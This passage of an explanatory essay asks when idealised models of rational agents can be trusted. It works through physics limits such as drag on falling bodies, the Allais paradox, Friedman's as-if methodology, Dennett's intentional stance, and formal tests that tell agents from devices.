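# When a simple model of an agent can be trusted: deciding whether an idealised account of choice applies to a given case

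## What is being asked, and how physics answers it

An idealised agent model formally describes a person, a firm or some other system as choosing the best option given its goals and beliefs. It leaves out real limits, such as the fact that people forget things, misjudge probabilities, run short of time, overlook options and change their minds about what they want. Economists use these models to predict how shoppers will respond to a tax or how firms will set their prices, and game theorists and computer scientists use similar ones. The predictions are good in some settings and bad in others, and it is hard to know which kind of setting a case falls into before relying on a prediction.

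Physicists also have to decide whether a simplified law applies to a given case, and they can often do so by calculation. Researchers who study human behaviour mostly cannot, and they disagree about what to do instead. Some check only whether a model's predictions come true, while others examine its assumptions, study the environment in which the choice is made, or treat choosing a model as a matter of trained judgement. Physics gives an idea of what a complete answer would look like.

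### The model

The standard version of the model, for choices whose results are uncertain, is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces it with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. She has two acts open to her (take it or leave it), and there are two states of the world that she cannot control (rain or no rain). Three outcomes can follow: she ends up dry but encumbered, dry and unencumbered, or wet. Each outcome o has a utility U(o), a number that measures how far she prefers it to the others. Each act A gives each outcome a probability P_A(o). The expected utility of the act is then

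EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes, and the rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

Suppose that the probability of rain is 0.6, and that the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry with the umbrella and 10 for staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella keeps her dry whether or not it rains, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, she ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she leaves it. Her choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

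Utility is different from money, as Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738. It can be sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but not for a pauper, because an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. The theory requires preferences to be consistent but not selfish, since someone can prefer giving money away to spending it on dinner. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The "as if" is needed because the theorem concerns the pattern of a person's choices and leaves open how they think when making them.

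The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory has different uses. Some philosophers offer it as an account of how people ought to decide. Economists have used it to describe how people do decide or, more modestly, to predict their choices without claiming anything about the mental process behind them. Evidence that people depart from the theory counts against the descriptive and predictive uses, but does not settle whether people ought to follow it. What follows concerns prediction and description.

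### Accurate enough for what?

No idealised model of an agent is exactly true of anybody, so it is more useful to ask whether its error is small enough for the job. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defines a model as adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if someone who uses it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use covers who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. Her example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in the sea when a hurricane is near. Its developers want forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their usual procedure in a climate like today's, to predict correctly whether the water at particular places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. If the forecasters are very likely to get this right, the model is adequate for that purpose, but that does not show whether it is adequate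 for any other.

Parker separates this kind of reliability from success on a single occasion, which may be luck. She also warns against calling a model "confirmed" when its results match some observations, because users then come to trust its other results too, including those distorted by its simplifications. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), a conference paper, describes a case in which climate scientists avoided this habit. They gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so for some other variables. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright, in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, go further and argue that most philosophical discussion of how to choose between theories is misguided because it remains fixed on truth and agreement with observation.

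A model's range of validity is the set of circumstances in which its error is small enough for the purpose at hand. Saying that a model "works" means that it is accurate enough for some purpose, even if the speaker doesn't name it. Suppose an economist predicts that a tax will cut petrol sales by 10 per cent, and sales fall by 8. That prediction may be accurate enough for a minister who wants to know whether the tax will raise money, but much too inaccurate for a refinery planning next month's deliveries. A stricter purpose narrows the range of validity even when drivers behave the same way.

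### A falling body

According to Galileo's law, a body dropped from rest falls ½gt² metres in t seconds, where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second per second. The law leaves out the air. (The economist Milton Friedman used it to defend unrealistic assumptions.) To find out how much difference the air makes, one adds it back into the calculation.

For everyday objects at everyday speeds, air resists motion with a force close to cv², where v is the speed and c depends on the density of the air and on the size and shape of the object. The resistance grows as the body speeds up, until it balances the body's weight mg. After that the body falls at a steady terminal speed, v_t = √(mg/c). Newton's second law then becomes

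dv/dt = g(1 − v²/v_t²),

and its solution for a body that starts from rest is v = v_t · tanh(gt/v_t). Adding up the distance covered gives

s = (v_t²/g) · ln cosh(gt/v_t),

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. Rosu and Aceves de la Cruz, in *Planetary g(t) for which resistive atmospheric falling is rising*, take the formula from a 1962 textbook by H. Davis, who compared it with 25 measurements of parachute falls.

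The formula does not look much like ½gt². The likeness appears when the ratio x = gt/v_t is small. This ratio compares the speed that the body would have reached without air to the speed at which air would stop it accelerating. For small x, ln cosh x is close to x²/2 − x⁴/12, and so

s ≈ ½gt² × (1 − x²/6).

The first factor is Galileo's law, and x²/6 is the proportion by which the law overshoots. *Atmospheric Drag*, a set of teaching notes from Texas A&M University, derives the same term differently, by treating drag as a small disturbance to the simple law and solving for drag's first effect.

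Suppose the ball has a terminal speed of 40 metres per second and the feather has a terminal speed of 1 metre per second.

| Body and time | x = gt/v_t | Simple law | With drag | Error of the simple law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2 seconds | 0.49 | 19.6 m | 18.9 m | about 4% too far |
| Ball, 10 seconds | 2.45 | 490 m | 288 m | about 70% too far |
| Feather, 2 seconds | 19.6 | 19.6 m | 1.9 m | about ten times too far |

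The simple law predicts that the ball and the feather will fall the same distance in two seconds. That is nearly right for the ball and badly wrong for the feather, and the ratio x distinguishes the two cases before either object is dropped. It also distinguishes the ball's early fall from its later fall, so the law's accuracy depends on the stage of the fall as well as on the object.

Long falls by people support this. *Nonlocal description of a falling body through the air* (2008) uses measurements of six men who fell 29,300 feet in 116 seconds. Galileo's law gives about 217,000 feet for that time, more than seven times too far. Fitting the drag formula to the same fall gives a terminal speed of 265.7 feet per second, while the measurements give 251.4. A disagreement of this size is unsurprising, because the formula leaves out the fact that air is thinner at 31,000 feet than at 2,000.

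The range of validity of Galileo's law can now take the form of an inequality. If the user can tolerate a small proportional error e, the law will do as long as

gt/v_t < √(6e).

For an error of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is about 0.245. The ball stays inside the range for one second and falls nearly five metres in that time. The feather leaves the range after a fortieth of a second, having fallen about three millimetres.

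The correction also works only within a limited range. For the feather after two seconds, 1 − x²/6 is about −63, so the corrected formula would place the feather more than a kilometre above the hand that dropped it. Texas A&M University warns that, however weak the drag, the correction term overwhelms the rest of the formula if the fall goes on long enough. A large correction is still a useful sign that neither the simple law nor the corrected one applies, even if it no longer measures how wrong they are.

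Newton's formula for the energy of a moving body, ½mv², behaves in the same manner. Special relativity replaces it with mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1), where c is now the speed of light, and for speeds well below that of light this is close to

½mv² × (1 + ¾v²/c²).

The Newtonian figure is therefore too low by a fraction of about ¾v²/c². For the Earth in its orbit, at 30 kilometres per second, this is less than one part in a hundred million. At a tenth of the speed of light it is three quarters of 1 per cent, which an engineer might ignore but a particle physicist would not. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the true energy is more than three times the Newtonian figure, so the approximation, which gives an excess of only about 60 per cent, is no longer reliable.

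### Why the error can be calculated

In both cases, the simple theory is a limit of a more general one. The general formula reduces to the simple one as drag approaches zero, or as speed becomes negligible compared with the speed of light. Away from the limit, the general formula includes terms that the simple one omits, and those terms make up the simple formula's error.

The limit has to be taken in some definite quantity. The mechanics course notes *Projectile motion with air resistance* say that anyone who calls a speed small should be able to answer "small compared to what?" Five metres per second is slow compared to the terminal speed of the ball but fast compared to that of the feather. Once they have a comparison, physicists can sometimes manage without knowing the full underlying theory. The notes show that one can write the drag on an object as a series in powers of v/v_s, where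 v_s is the speed of sound, without knowing what function the series represents. A few experiments then fix the constants. Physicists call the result an effective theory. It works at speeds well below that of sound and is not meant for higher ones. The speed at which it breaks down depends on the constants and on how much error the user will accept.

It also matters that the constants are obtained independently of the prediction. A ball's mass and width, with the density of the air, are enough to estimate its terminal speed, and so the error in Galileo's law, without dropping the ball.

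The estimate is only as reliable as the general theory behind it, which also has limits. At low speeds air resists in proportion to v rather than v², because of its viscosity, or stickiness. Which kind of resistance dominates depends mainly on the Reynolds number, ρDv/η, where ρ is the density of the air, D the width of the object and η the viscosity. *Projectile motion with air resistance* estimates the ratio of the v² force to the v force at about 600 for a baseball at 5 metres per second, about 1 for a raindrop at half a metre per second, and about one ten-millionth for the oil drops in Robert Millikan's experiment on the charge of the electron. The drag formula in the table above suits baseballs but would give badly wrong results for Millikan's drops.

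*COVID-19 in air suspensions* (Stariolo 2020) illustrates both how to find a model's range of validity and how the search can go wrong. Stariolo wanted to know which droplets from a sneeze are big enough for free fall to describe their motion. A droplet falling from 1.7 metres lands at no more than 5.77 metres per second, the speed it would reach without air. So he calculated the drag at that speed and how large a droplet must be for its weight to exceed it. This is an efficient way to bound an error, because it needs only the worst case. But he calculated the drag with Stokes' law, the formula for slow, viscous flow, which he himself says holds for Reynolds numbers below 1. At the size and speed in question, the Reynolds number is around 150 and the real drag is several times stronger than Stokes' law gives, so the true threshold size is considerably larger than the one he reports.

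Taking a limit can also mislead. *Idealisation*, a set of lecture notes, sets out the philosopher John Norton's distinction between approximations and idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system, while an idealisation is another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties roughly match those of the real one. Dropping the drag terms from the equation for a skydiver gives an approximation, and imagining the skydiver in a vacuum gives an idealisation. The two agree in this case, but they do not always agree when a limit is taken. As a capsule of unit radius grows longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinitely long capsule. As a sphere grows, its ratio approaches 0, but an infinite sphere has no surface, so it cannot stand in for a very large one.

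An idealised agent is an idealisation in Norton's sense, an imaginary chooser without a real person's limits. We would need separate evidence to conclude that real people come to choose as this agent does when their limits ease a little.

### Where physicists have to look and see

Many cases in physics are less tidy than falling balls. Water flows through a pipe in smooth layers when it moves slowly but becomes turbulent when it moves fast, and the formulas for smooth flow then fail. In the 1880s, Osborne Reynolds located the change by feeding a thread of dye into water running through glass tubes and watching for the point at which the thread broke up. The equations of fluid motion had been published decades earlier, but nobody had derived that point from them. The usual figure for the onset of turbulence is a Reynolds number of about 2,000, but an experimenter who takes great care to keep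 out disturbances can keep the flow smooth well beyond it.

Physicists learned by experiment where this simple law stops applying. Reynolds found both the point of change and the right quantity to measure, so the same number works for wide and narrow pipes, and for oil and water. A psychologist who has found that people stop behaving rationally in one laboratory task is in a weaker position, because a boundary found by experiment can be applied to other cases only if one knows which variable it is a boundary in.

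In other cases physicists have neither a derivation nor a measured boundary. The philosopher Otto Neurath gave the example, later taken up by Nancy Cartwright, of a banknote that the wind carries across a square in Vienna. Gravity and moving air act on the note, yet no physicist can predict where it will land. Cartwright doubts that anyone is justified in claiming that mechanics would give the answer if somebody could measure every gust and had a large enough computer, because the successes of mechanics come from arrangements in which physicists already know how to write down the forces. Her doubt fits a wider view, which *Idealisation* outlines, that the fundamental laws leave out relevant causes and are not true descriptions, while less fundamental laws may be good enough approximations. One can reject the wider view and still accept her point about the banknote, since nobody has an error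 estimate for that case.

The contrast with the behavioural sciences is therefore one of degree, but it is still a large one.

### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that has troubled expected utility theory ever since. The first choice is between

- 1A: 1 million dollars for certain, and
- 1B: a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

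The second is between

- 2A: an 11 per cent chance of 1 million and otherwise nothing, and
- 2B: a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose 1A and 2B, though how many varies a good deal from one experiment to another. Neither answer is odd by itself. On average 1B pays 1.39 million, more than the certain million, but as Bernoulli saw, someone for whom the first million matters far more than the next four may reasonably turn it down. And 2B offers five times the prize for a chance that is smaller by only one percentage point. The trouble lies in the combination. Write U(0), U(1) and U(5) for the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. Expected utility theory then requires:

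- 1A over 1B: U(1) > 0.10·U(5) + 0.89·U(1) + 0.01·U(0), so 0.11·U(1) > 0.10·U(5) + 0.01·U(0).
- 2B over 2A: 0.10·U(5) + 0.90·U(0) > 0.11·U(1) + 0.89·U(0), so 0.10·U(5) + 0.01·U(0) > 0.11·U(1).

The second line is the first with the inequality reversed. No utilities whatever can satisfy both, however cautious or greedy the chooser may be.

It helps to picture a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of dollars.

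| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 2A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2B | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one takes. Without that column, the two choices are identical. Under the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a component common to both options should not affect the preference between them. It evidently does affect the preferences of people who answer 1A and 2B.

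Whether those people are making a mistake is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory's rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), counts attitudes to risk among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory characterises all rational preferences. But anyone who used the theory to predict these choices would expect people who choose 1A to choose 2A as well, and those who choose 1B to choose 2B, and would be wrong about many of them.

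A physicist who relied on Galileo's law for the feather would be wrong too, but could have predicted the error from gt/v_t. Expected utility theory has no corresponding quantity. It contains only utilities and probabilities, and every combination of these yields choices that obey the independence axiom, so no combination can show where people stop obeying it. Allais had to know or guess where to look for violations, because one cannot work out from the theory that they are likely when one of the options is certain. Nor can one work out whether they will affect one chooser in twenty or half of them, or whether they will appear when the choice is between pension plans instead of imaginary millions.

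A defender of the theory might answer that more general theories of choice do now exist, and that some of them contain expected utility as a special case. This is correct, and it narrows the gap. In rank-dependent utility, for example, a function w converts probabilities into the weights that people give them in deciding. Set U(0) = 0, U(1) = 1 and U(5) = k. The common pair of answers then requires

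1 − w(0.99) > w(0.10)·(k − 1) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

If weights equal probabilities, so that w(p) = p, the theory reduces to expected utility, both ends of this line equal 0.01, and no value of k fits between them. If the step from 99 per cent to certainty carries more weight than the step from 10 per cent to 11, some value of k does fit, and the theory allows the pattern. The general theory therefore contains the simple one as a special case, and the shape of w plays a role much like that of drag for the falling body.

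The terminal speed in the drag formula follows from the ball's mass and width and the density of the air, all of which one can measure before the ball moves. Choice theorists have no such prior measurement for w, so they estimate it by fitting it to people's choices among gambles, which are the very behaviour in question. Rank-dependent utility also does not specify how w will differ for another person, a larger sum, or a decision about a job or a house.

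## The view that only predictions count

In the 1940s economists argued over whether firms behave as textbooks describe. In the textbook account, a firm raises its output until the cost of making one more unit (its marginal cost) equals the income from selling it (its marginal revenue), because any further unit would lose money. Some researchers asked businessmen how they decided, and many said they worked from average costs. Others pointed out that the manager of a complicated factory could not calculate all his marginal costs. The critics concluded that the theory gave a false picture of business.

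Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that businessmen's accounts of their decisions are the wrong kind of evidence. He compared asking for them to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. In his view, the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience, whether they concern the future or past events that nobody has yet looked into. Economists should reject a hypothesis if its predictions fail more often than a rival's, and can place great confidence in one that has survived many chances to fail.

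He reasoned that every theory leaves almost everything out. A fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Nobody wants that, though most people would object to a theory that ignored the traders' costs. Observing that traders have both costs and eye colours does not show which of them matters. To find out, one has to see whether the theory's predictions get worse when it omits them. Critics who ask for more realism therefore need predictions to decide which details are worth including.

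### Leaves, billiards and firms

Friedman made up an as-if model to show how a theory with absurd assumptions can predict well. His hypothesis is that the leaves on a tree grow as if each had tried to get as much sunlight as possible, given the positions of its neighbours, and as if it knew the physics of light and could move at once to any free spot. This implies that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so, or not at all, on a northern slope or where something shades the south side. These implications fit what we see. Leaves do not calculate or move about, but the hypothesis is only that their density comes out as though they did.

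One could replace the statement about sunlight with a list of rules that gives one leaf density for a tree in an open field, another for a tree in a forest on a northern slope, and so on. The statement summarises the list in a single line. It also lets the user work out an answer for a tree that is not on the list, which makes it both more useful and riskier than the list.

The same goes for an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots well by supposing that he knew the mathematics of colliding balls, judged the angles exactly by eye and calculated very quickly. Nobody thinks he does this. We trust the prediction because a player who could not somehow reach nearly the same result would not be an expert. The word "expert" limits the model to people who have already shown that they can make the shots.

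Friedman thought the same reasoning extended easily to firms. He proposed that, in a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they were trying to maximise their expected returns and had all the information they needed to succeed. A businessman may say that he prices at average cost, and a billiard player may say that he "just figures it out" and rubs a rabbit's foot, but Friedman thought neither statement tests the hypothesis about how the speaker behaves.

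### The circumstances in which a model works

Friedman asks when a theory works as well as whether it works. In discussing Galileo's law, he writes that the important problem is to specify the circumstances in which the formula works or, more precisely, how large its error is in different circumstances. He treats this specification as an essential part of the hypothesis, and one that scientists are especially likely to revise as they gain experience. On this account, the hypothesis that firms maximise returns is unfinished until somebody specifies where it holds and how closely.

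The drag calculation gives the range of validity for falling bodies. Friedman admits that he cannot give one for the leaves: "I do not know what these circumstances are or how to define them." He expects the range to depend on such things as the kind of tree and the soil, but not on whether leaves can do mathematics or move from place to place.

He also denies that anyone can find the range by examining the assumptions. Galileo's law works for a ball but fails for a feather, though neither falls in a vacuum, so the lack of a vacuum does not tell us where the law will fail. In his view, we call the assumption false for the feather because we have found that the law fails there. Once we know the range, we may say that the vacuum assumption holds for compact balls over short drops, but this is only a convenient summary of what we have learned by other means.

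This is right about air pressure alone, but less convincing when we also know the object's mass and width. Friedman accepts that a more general theory can then give the error for falling bodies, and he wanted economists to have one for competition, partly to work out when the simpler theory was good enough. So his denial is best understood as applying where no general theory is available, which is usually the case in economics.

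In the fourth part of the essay, Friedman divided a hypothesis into an abstract model and a set of rules for using it. The model can be exact and complete, as in geometry, where a line has no width, but the rules that connect it to real things cannot be complete. A chalk mark on a blackboard counts as a line when a lecturer draws a demand curve, as a surface when she colours in a country on a map, and as a solid for the manufacturer who wants to know how much chalk people use. Friedman wanted scientists to write down as many of these rules as they could. But each new case has features that the rules do not cover, and he thought nobody could teach scientists to judge which of these features to ignore. They had to learn it through experience in the right scientific company.

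The view that only predictions count has a gap, because someone who must decide today whether to trust a model has not yet seen how its prediction turns out. They have to rely on a record of past cases and an expert's judgement that the new case resembles them.

### Why firms might behave as if they maximised

The resemblance would be easier to judge if we knew why the as-if model worked. Friedman suggests that competition explains it. Firms may decide by habit or even at random, but those whose choices happen to match a well-informed maximiser's will prosper and expand. The others lose money and eventually close unless somebody keeps funding them.

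The economist Armen Alchian had developed this idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He pointed out that when the future is uncertain, a firm cannot simply choose the most profitable action, because each action could lead to many different profits. A firm survives by actually making a profit, whether through foresight, imitation or luck. Alchian imagined thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where traffic will still be moving later, even though no driver chose wisely. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will appear there instead.

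Alchian's argument supports predictions about which kinds of firm will be common. It gives much less reason to expect that any particular firm will respond correctly to next month's tax. It also suggests some conditions for using the as-if model, because selection can favour only practices that some firm has tried, and it takes time. Suppose that firms with a good pricing rule grow by 8 per cent a year and firms with a poor one by 5 per cent. If they start at the same size, the better firms are only 15 per cent larger after five years, and take about 25 years to become twice as large. If the best rule changes every five years, most of the market will never be using it. The argument has little bearing on a person choosing a pension, because choosing badly does not put them out of business.

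Friedman put more weight on the countless times economists had used the hypothesis without contradicting it. He conceded that this record is scattered over many papers, is very hard to document, and becomes part of the folklore of the subject. Such a record might justify general confidence in the model, but it is a poor source for the specification he asked for, because somebody would need to have noted where the model did badly and by how much.

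### Treating a thing as an agent

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) reaches a similar view by asking when it is correct to say that something has beliefs and desires. He compares several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Under the physical stance, we predict from its material make-up and the laws of physics. Under the design stance, we assume it will do what it was designed to do, as most people do when they look at an alarm clock to see when it will ring. This is much easier than studying the clock's springs or battery, but it doesn't work if someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium.

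Taking the intentional stance means treating something as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to want and, from what it has had the chance to learn, what it ought to believe. One then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants given those beliefs. Dennett says that this works with people almost all the time, with most other mammals most of the time, and to some extent with clams, chess computers and thermostats. He holds that if the strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, that thing really is a believer.

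The advantage is largely that it takes less effort. In his earlier paper *Intentional Systems*, Dennett grants that one could in principle predict a chess computer's next move by tracing the energy through its circuits, but calls this a pointless and herculean labour. Assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules takes only a moment, though the resulting prediction is vaguer. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimates that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about 90 per cent of the legal moves in chess, which would leave three moves out of 30.

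Dennett makes the idea of a shorter description precise with a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. Sending the rule that produced it takes far fewer. If the printer got 20 dots wrong, one can send the rule and a list of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so the list adds about 200 bits and the total is still far below 900. With enough errors, this description is no longer shorter than the dot-by-dot version. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anybody has thought of it. One can also send only the rule, which is shorter still but gets some dots wrong. Someone who describes a person by their goals similarly accepts some errors in exchange for a shorter description.

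A critic might object that this makes having beliefs depend on the observer's limits. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the stock market days ahead by tracking particles. He thinks they would still be missing something if they did not also see us as agents. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes the stricter condition that describing a thing by its goals is worthwhile when no single mechanism accounts for the same range of behaviour. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that those episodes share and its other behaviour lacks. A simple thermostat does one thing with one switch, so the switch accounts for all its behaviour and describing its goals adds little.

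Friedman also thought that the gains from a more accurate theory had to outweigh the trouble of using it. Dennett recommends starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards "as circumstances dictate", and sets aside the difficult question of how to interpret irrational behaviour. That is reasonable advice for someone who can watch the agent and correct the model, but neither Dennett's view nor Friedman's gives a way to tell beforehand which circumstances will require a revision.

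### Two robots

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a post by Scott Alexander, describes a machine that rolls forward, sweeps a camera around and fires a laser at anything whose image contains enough blue. Someone watching it would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects, and that goal would predict its behaviour very well in an ordinary room. But suppose the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. An agent that wanted less blue in the world would destroy the projector, whereas the robot shoots at the hologram, without effect, every time it enters. If someone fits a colour-reversing lens to the camera, the robot starts shooting yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens.

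An observer could keep the agent model by changing the goal, for example to reducing whatever looks blue to the camera, except for holograms. The post compares this to overfitting, where a curve is bent to pass through every known point and so predicts new ones badly. Each change to the goal accounts for a failure that has already happened. The program itself takes a few lines to describe and predicts the robot's behaviour in all of these rooms.

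The agent model can also fail for a robot that, unlike this one, contains something like a goal. *Reducing Agents*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a robot that plays Connect 4, the game in which players drop discs into an upright grid and try to get four in a row. It has beaten you 37 times running, and its code explicitly searches for the move with the best outcome. Yet if the rules change so that five in a row wins, the robot still tries for four. If you cover the top of the grid for a few seconds as it releases a disc, it continues as though the disc had gone in, whereas a player who wanted to win would have waited.

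The change of rules is the weaker case, because one could fairly say that the robot has always wanted four in a row. With the blocked grid, a defender of the agent model could say that the robot falsely believes it has moved. That description is sensible and predicts the next move correctly, but one would have to know that the program never checks whether a disc has landed, and 37 wins on an open grid could not have revealed this. *Reducing Agents* recommends using the agent model where it works and finding out exactly where and how it fails, which is the specification Friedman asked for.

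People are harder to model because nobody can read their program. The same post quotes Alexander on dieting. With a cookie in front of him, he may feel an urge to eat it, but he would have no urge to press a button that sent a cookie from the shop straight to his stomach. A model in which he simply wants to have eaten cookies correctly predicts an urge in the first situation but wrongly predicts one in the second.

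### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They suppose that an observer records what a system senses and what it does, and then considers two kinds of explanation. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs: "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent is something that picks the best action for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule, which gives

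P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here M_g is the probability of the system's actions under the agent models, averaged over the possible goals and error rates. M_d is the corresponding average over devices.

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any of the balloons. A device could respond only to the kind of square in front of it (six kinds) and to its own last move (four), which makes 24 situations. The device model has to learn the response to each situation. In a new situation it gives each of the four directions a probability of one quarter, and it raises the probability of a response as that response recurs. The device model therefore fits better when the behaviour repeats a few simple responses, and the agent model fits better when the triangle takes a long and varied route to a balloon.

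The table shows how well each model predicted the moves. Each score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the moves, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
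| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Made for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route favours the agent model by more than 900 to 1, and the circles favour the device model by over 200 million to 1. The roundabout route is still strong evidence for the agent model, because a device that simply reacted to walls would rarely reach such an awkwardly placed balloon. So the method can detect goals in imperfect behaviour, which a test that required perfect rationality could not do.

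The change of balloon shows how much the result depends on which explanations the observer considers. The agent model scored 30.3 when its goals could change along the way, but 92.1 when Orseau and colleagues required a single goal throughout, and the device model then won easily. They acknowledge this dependence and call the result a subjective probability. It also depends on how the observer measures complexity. If the observer penalises explanations that take long to compute but ignores the time agents spend planning, almost everything may look like an agent, so the paper suggests a further penalty on agents.

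Another problem is that the formula compares only two explanations, so it can give one a high probability when both are useless. For the random walk, it gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, but giving every direction a probability of one quarter at every step would score 138.6, which is better than either model.

The method also would not help with the blue-minimising robot before it met a hologram. In ordinary rooms, "shoot whatever looks blue" and "reduce the amount of blue" lead to the same shots. The calculation might favour one explanation because it is simpler, but the shots fit both equally well. To tell them apart by the robot's behaviour, the observer has to think of a situation in which they predict different actions.

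Some recent work on language models looks for such situations. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a definition from Kenton and colleagues, on which an agent is a system that would change its policy if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently. The blue-minimising robot is not an agent by that definition, however it behaves in an ordinary room. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues used small subtasks to estimate each model's capabilities, then measured how fully it used them in a larger task that needed them. Most of the models did not use their capabilities fully, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference. An observer who predicted their performance from the goal and their abilities would have overestimated it. The study tested models from early 2025, and the result may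 not hold for later ones.

### Looking under the bonnet

The philosopher Daniel Hausman turned this kind of worry into an objection to Friedman in a short essay, *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992). A good used car drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, and a road test checks exactly that. By Friedman's reasoning, someone buying a used car should therefore ignore what a mechanic finds in the engine, which is plainly bad advice. The mechanic would have nothing to add if the buyer had a complete record of the car's future performance, but a road test covers only a few miles on a few roads, and the buyer wants to know how the car will run next winter. A theory's record of success is limited in the same way, so looking at how the theory works helps in judging whether it will continue to succeed in conditions that the record does not cover.

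Friedman's example of the leaves supports this. Suppose somebody builds a high wall on the south side of a tree. If its leaves could move instantly to any free position, as the model assumes, they would have moved by evening. Real leaves stay on their twigs, so the tree adjusts over months or years by growing new leaves and shedding old ones. The as-if model will therefore be wrong about the tree next week, though it may be accurate in ten years. The leaves' inability to move determines the model's range of validity here, although Friedman expected it to play no part. Anyone who knows how leaves come to be where they are can see this before the prediction fails.

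Friedman's best reply starts from the example of the traders' eyes. A mechanic who opens the bonnet sees hundreds of things but worries about only a few, such as a cracked hose. He knows from how other cars have performed that the hose matters and the colour of the engine block does not. Inspecting the engine therefore brings in predictive evidence from related cases, which Friedman explicitly allows. He says that an assumption of one theory may be a testable implication about some other class of events, and that its success there indirectly supports the theory. How much support it gives depends on how closely related we judge the two classes to be. He expects economists, who have often seen the assumption of self-interest work, to accept it in a theory of racial discrimination by employers sooner than sociologists will.

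This answers Hausman's charge that the method ignores a model's inner workings, but it greatly weakens the claim that the realism of assumptions is irrelevant. Evidence about how people make decisions now counts whenever it bears on cases like the one being considered, and how much weight it deserves is again a matter of judgement.

Friedman uses such evidence himself when he discusses American cigarette firms. To predict how a permanent rise in the cigarette tax would affect retail prices, he would treat the firms as perfect competitors selling an identical product. But perfect competitors would have cut production under the price controls of the Second World War, because their costs were rising while their prices were capped. The cigarette firms instead kept to the legal prices and produced substantially more. Friedman says economists would doubtless have recognised beforehand that the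 competitive model was wrong for this problem. He explains that each firm wanted to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand, and that the excess-profits tax passed much of the cost of doing so to the government. An economist could have learned this in advance only by looking into what the firms wanted and what it would cost them, because a record of correct predictions about cigarette taxes would not have included it.

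## The view that the assumptions must be checked

An economist who looked into what the cigarette firms wanted could have seen that the competitive model would fail under wartime price controls. That is a reason to check a model's assumptions, but a model has many. In a model of the petrol market, economists may assume that drivers know every price, that stations maximise profits, that all petrol is the same and that nobody runs out of petrol on the motorway. All of these assumptions are false, but knowing that does not show whether to use the model. People who want to check assumptions have therefore tried to work out which ones matter and how close to true those need to be.

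### Three meanings of one assumption

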